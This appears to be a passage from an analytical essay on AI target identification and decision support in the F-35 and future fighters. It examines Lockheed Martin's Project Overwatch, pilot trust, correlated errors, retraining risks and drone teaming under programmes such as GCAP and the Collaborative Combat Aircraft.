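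According to Lockheed Martin, the model "resolved ID ambiguities among emitters" during a flight from Nellis Air Force Base. Engineers then used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded the new version for the next flight. Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026) adds that the model was small enough to run on the jet's computers and the company paid for the project itself, outside any Air Force contract.

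The "minutes" cover only the retraining. Trevithick points out that nobody has disclosed how long it took to get the data off the aircraft and load the new version. The time saved is also hard to judge because the existing process varies widely in length. Breaking Defense reports that updates can take months for older aircraft, but that the Air Force unit responsible can now finish them within hours for a growing number of systems.

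Lockheed Martin has published no error rate, no count of the radars involved and no account of how the pilot responded. It says the model shortened the pilot's decision time but gives no figures. The announcement is good evidence that such a model can run in flight, but it doesn't show how often the model is right. Since then, no further test or plan to install the model across the fleet has become public. The Jerusalem Post reported in February that moving from a test flight to operational use can take three years or more.

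### Two answers about one radar

A Lockheed Martin spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot saw identifications from both the existing system and the AI, displayed in the same way. The pilot can compare the two, but also has the new problem of what to do when they differ.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the existing system is right 90 per cent of the time and the AI 95 per cent, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that when both are wrong they give different answers. They will disagree on 14.5 per cent of the radars. In those disagreements, the AI will be right about 66 per cent of the time, the existing system 31 per cent, and neither 3 per cent. Although the AI is right 95 per cent of the time overall, a pilot who always sides with it will be wrong in about one disagreement in three.

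In this example, agreement always means that both systems are right. In practice, agreement would be weaker evidence, because both systems presumably use signals from the same receivers. If a receiver distorts a signal, both could give the pilot the same wrong answer. A second program working on the same signal is therefore less independent than a second sensor, although Lockheed Martin calls the AI's identification "independent".

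### Where description ends and advice begins

Project Overwatch describes a radar and does not recommend any action, but "resolving" an ambiguity can still affect what the pilot does. If the display names one radar instead of listing two possible ones, the pilot may plan a route or an attack without realising that there was any doubt.

One way to place a machine's output is to ask what the pilot would still have to decide if the output were correct.

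| Output | What the pilot still has to decide |
|---|---|
| "Probably an SA-20, 85 per cent" | Whether the evidence is good enough, and what to do |
| "Hostile" | Whether to respond, and how |
| "Meets the rules for a hostile declaration" | Whether to attack, and how |
| Threats listed in order of urgency | Whether to deal with them in that order |
| "Attack this one first" | Whether to accept |

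The pilot has less left to decide further down the table, but there is no row at which description suddenly becomes advice. Even the step from a percentage to the word "hostile" involves a judgement about consequences. Let p be the probability that an aircraft is hostile, c the harm of attacking it if it is friendly, and b the harm of sparing it if it is hostile. Attacking causes less expected harm when

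(1 − p)c < pb, or p > c / (b + c)

If attacking a friend is nine times as bad as sparing an enemy, an aircraft should be attacked only when the chance that it is hostile is above 90 per cent. If the enemy is about to sink a ship, attacking a friend might be only four times as bad, and the threshold would fall to 80 per cent. An aircraft with an 85 per cent chance of being hostile should therefore be a target in the second case but not in the first. A system that shows only "hostile" has a threshold built in, and whoever set it has already weighed those harms. The pilot sets the threshold in the F-35's rules-of-engagement assistant by programming the rule. In a learned model, an engineer might set it months earlier, or retraining might shift it unintentionally.

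The F-35's sensor scheduler also influences the pilot's choice of target, without proposing one. It gives more sensor time to the tracks that its software ranks highly, so those tracks become more accurate and their identifications more certain. They are then more likely than other tracks to meet the rules for an attack. If two aircraft start out equally dangerous, the pilot is likely to deal first with the one that received more sensor time.

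The pilot can still make the final decision, as The Jerusalem Post says happens under Project Overwatch, while the software answers more and more of the questions that lead up to it. Rules that only forbid AI from choosing targets would miss much of the software's influence on that decision. The newspaper also notes that little is public about how and when people overrule AI recommendations.

### What AI would share with fusion

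The strongest reason to treat the F-35 as a precedent for AI is that the most dangerous errors in both would look the same to the pilot. If the AI misidentified a radar, the radar would appear as a normal symbol, just as a fused track with the wrong identity does. The box listing a track's sources might not help, because the sensor could have worked perfectly while the model misinterpreted its signal. The pilot would need to see which features of the signal led to the identification and which other radar types nearly matched.

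Pilots would also be just as short of time. Lockheed Martin justifies the AI by saying that "operators don't have time to synthesize data in combat". If that is true, they don't have time to check the AI's synthesis either, at least not for every radar, so its mistakes would be harder to catch.

Errors could also spread through a formation in much the same way. If four people each had a 5 per cent chance of misidentifying a radar, and their mistakes were unrelated, all four would get it wrong about once in 160,000 times. Four copies of one model with the same error rate, receiving almost the same signal, could all get it wrong nearly once in 20 times. Each F-35 could make the error separately, without receiving it over MADL. A wingman's agreement would again be little evidence that the identification was correct, as when four aircraft carry the same incomplete mission data file.

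Public accounts of the F-35 describe in most detail how crews dealt with duplicate tracks, which are easy to see. They include almost nothing about how crews dealt with wrong identities, although that is the closest precedent for AI that identifies targets or gives advice.

### Where AI would be different

The F-35's tracking errors tend to follow from geometry and timing, which pilots can learn. Venable's interviewees knew, for example, that duplicates could appear when they turned away from a threat that no other F-35 had on radar. A learned model gets its rules from training examples, and its mistakes may depend on a combination of signal features that no pilot can see. It might identify a radar correctly for weeks and then fail when the radar's operator changes a setting slightly, and nothing in the cockpit would show the pilot that the change caused the failure.

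The SA-20 case shows another possible difference. The existing system failed to identify the radar, so the gap was visible and people with other intelligence could fill it. A learned model that cannot label a radar as unknown would give pilots a wrong name instead of no name. Lockheed Martin has not said how its model handles an unfamiliar radar.

Frequent retraining would make it harder for pilots to learn when to trust the model. Suppose a pilot sees 20 identifications on a flight and later finds out that all 20 were correct. That record is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14 per cent. (The usual 95 per cent limit is the rate e at which (1 − e)²⁰ = 0.05.) Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 correct identifications in a row, or 15 such flights. If engineers retrain the model after every flight, the pilot sees only about 20 identifications from each version.

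Retraining can also make a model misidentify signals it used to identify correctly. After it learns a new radar type, it may assign that type to signals that used to fall clearly under another. If the automated tool mislabels a recorded signal, the model will learn the mistake and repeat it wherever that signal appears. Engineers can catch some of these faults by running each new version on a large set of old recordings before loading it. Lockheed Martin has not said whether it did so between the flights.

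The difference is partly one of degree. New mission data files also change what the F-35 recognises, and the Pentagon test office has found for years that software updates broke functions that used to work. But those updates come months apart, which gives squadrons some time to discover new faults and tell each other about them.

AI that gives advice differs more from the F-35's sensor fusion than AI that identifies targets does. Testers can compare an identification with the records of a test range, but a recommendation usually has no true answer to compare it with. If the computer advises a pilot to attack the nearer of two missile sites and the attack succeeds, attacking the other might still have been better. The methods testers use to score the fused picture would therefore work for an AI like the one in Project Overwatch, but only partly for an AI adviser.

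A pilot can also follow a recommendation without understanding the situation behind it. Suppose the computer advises a turn to the south because a missile site lies ahead, and the site then switches off and starts to move. Unlike a pilot who had worked out the reason for the turn, one who only followed the advice would not know to reconsider and would have to wait for the next instruction. In the icing and air-defence experiments, wrong advice usually did more harm than wrong information. There is no test of that comparison in the F-35's public record, because the aircraft mostly leaves tactical choices to the pilot.

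Advice can also be bad even when the picture is perfect, because the software has to weigh fuel, risk to the aircraft, the value of the target and what the commander wants, and may weigh them differently from the pilot. Checking the map would not reveal this, because every symbol on it would be correct.

### Could the AI show its own doubts?

Designers could respond to many of these objections by having an AI system display its confidence, list the alternatives it rejected and warn the pilot when it disagrees with another source. In some respects, such a system could show the pilot more than the fusion software does, since that software can merge two reports that barely match without indicating it. The Project Overwatch flight already gave the pilot two identifications to compare, although Lockheed Martin has not said whether the display highlighted differences between them.

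Checking such warnings would take up some of the time the AI is supposed to save. With the invented figures above, a pilot facing 40 radars would get about six disagreements, which would take a minute and a half to check at 15 seconds each. Designers could show warnings only for the radars that matter to the next decision, but then the software would also be filtering which disagreements the pilot sees.

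The AI's confidence figure, like the F-35's existing one, would help only if it matched how often the system is right. Testers would have to check this after each retraining and include radars that were not in the model's training data, because its confidence can be accurate for familiar signals but far too high for new ones. A warning that the two systems disagree would not catch an error they share.

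The reply therefore reduces the difference between AI and fusion but does not remove it. The F-35 already shows a confidence level and a list of sources. Before relying on the same features to make an AI safe, air forces could find out whether they help pilots catch mistakes.

### What designers expect of the next pilots

People who build and fly advanced fighters now often describe the pilot as the leader of a team. Edgewing, which is designing a fighter for Britain, Italy and Japan, used the phrase "flying team captain" for an aircraft that will direct drones and have AI support for its pilots, according to West (2026), in *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin*. Lockheed Martin's *Future Fighters* quotes an American general who calls the F-35 "the quarterback of the entire fight". The US Air Force used the same word for an F-22 pilot who directed a drone in October 2026.

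These comparisons fit the "tactician" better than the information manager. A quarterback chooses the play and can see the field directly, but the pilot in these plans would see most of the battlefield through software.

Lockheed Martin cites the F-35 as a precedent. *Future Fighters* gives the F-35's record of sharing information as a reason to keep pilots in combat alongside AI and drones, and the company presents Project Overwatch as next-generation technology on an existing aircraft. Edgewing's description, as West reports it, does not mention the F-35. Neither company discusses what duplicate tracks or wrong identities on the F-35 might mean for pilots who receive AI advice.

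The fighter planned under the British-Italian-Japanese Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) is still being designed, so there should be time to change how its cockpit shows uncertainty. In July, the three governments gave Edgewing an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion to finish the concept phase and do more detailed design, with delivery planned for 2035 (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*).

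Rinke (2026) reports in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* that the French and German leaders agreed in June to scrap the fighter planned under the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a Franco-German-Spanish programme, after a long dispute over control and specifications. The "combat cloud", a secure network meant to link the fighter with drones, may continue under the FCAS name. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had openly questioned whether a new crewed fighter still made sense for his country's air force.

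An alliance of Airbus, the missile maker MBDA and six German companies wants to build a new fighter jet despite the collapse of FCAS, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. By late October, the German government still had to choose between its own programme and joining GCAP. Airbus's defence chief said in *Mit GCAP hätten wir eher einen Bomber* (2026) that joining GCAP would give Germany "more of a bomber". A few days later, Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026) reported that Airbus was still interested in a GCAP deal. Aviation Week's *Airbus Wants Decision Soon On Future Fighter Plan* says the company will follow the German and Spanish governments' lead.

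Boeing is building the F-47, the U.S. Air Force's next crewed fighter. More information is public about the drones meant to fly with the service's fighters, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The Air Force wants 500 of these drones ready for combat by 2032 and eventually 1,000 (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The F-22 will control them first. Aeronautics Magazine quotes an Air Force assessment that called pairing them with the F-35A and other fighters only "an emerging consideration".

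In the October demonstration, the F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, a drone made by the American company Anduril, and the drone's software determined how to carry them out. The person proposed the action and the machine interpreted it, which reverses the usual arrangement for advice. After an F-22 pilot controlled another drone in 2025, a Lockheed Martin (2025) executive praised the "simple and intuitive interfaces" that let the pilot of a single-seat aircraft control a drone. A simple interface makes it easier to give an order, but the pilot also has to check whether the drone's software has interpreted it correctly.

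### More aircraft, more tracks

F-35 pilots may eventually have to do the same. In September 2026, Anduril released a photograph of a YFQ-44A flying alongside an F-35 during an exercise in July. D'Urso (2026), in an Aviationist article about a rival drone's similar flight, stresses that the F-35 did not control the YFQ-44A, which flew under its own mission software. *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) describes the flights as preparation for a real demonstration of teamwork. The flights show which aircraft F-35 pilots may have to work with, but not how well the pilots would manage.

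Drones that share what they detect would give each F-35 more tracks to fuse. In the earlier example, four F-35s tracked the same 20 aircraft, so each received 60 tracks from its wingmen. If each F-35 brought two drones that shared tracks in the same way, it would receive 220. An association test that rejects 5 per cent of true matches would reject about eleven instead of three, and each rejection could put a duplicate on the map.

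The pilot would also need to know each drone's fuel, weapons and current task, and what its software was about to do. For example, a drone ordered to protect an area might identify a friendly aircraft as hostile. Unless the drone reports that identification before acting on it, the pilot may not learn of the mistake until the drone turns towards the aircraft.
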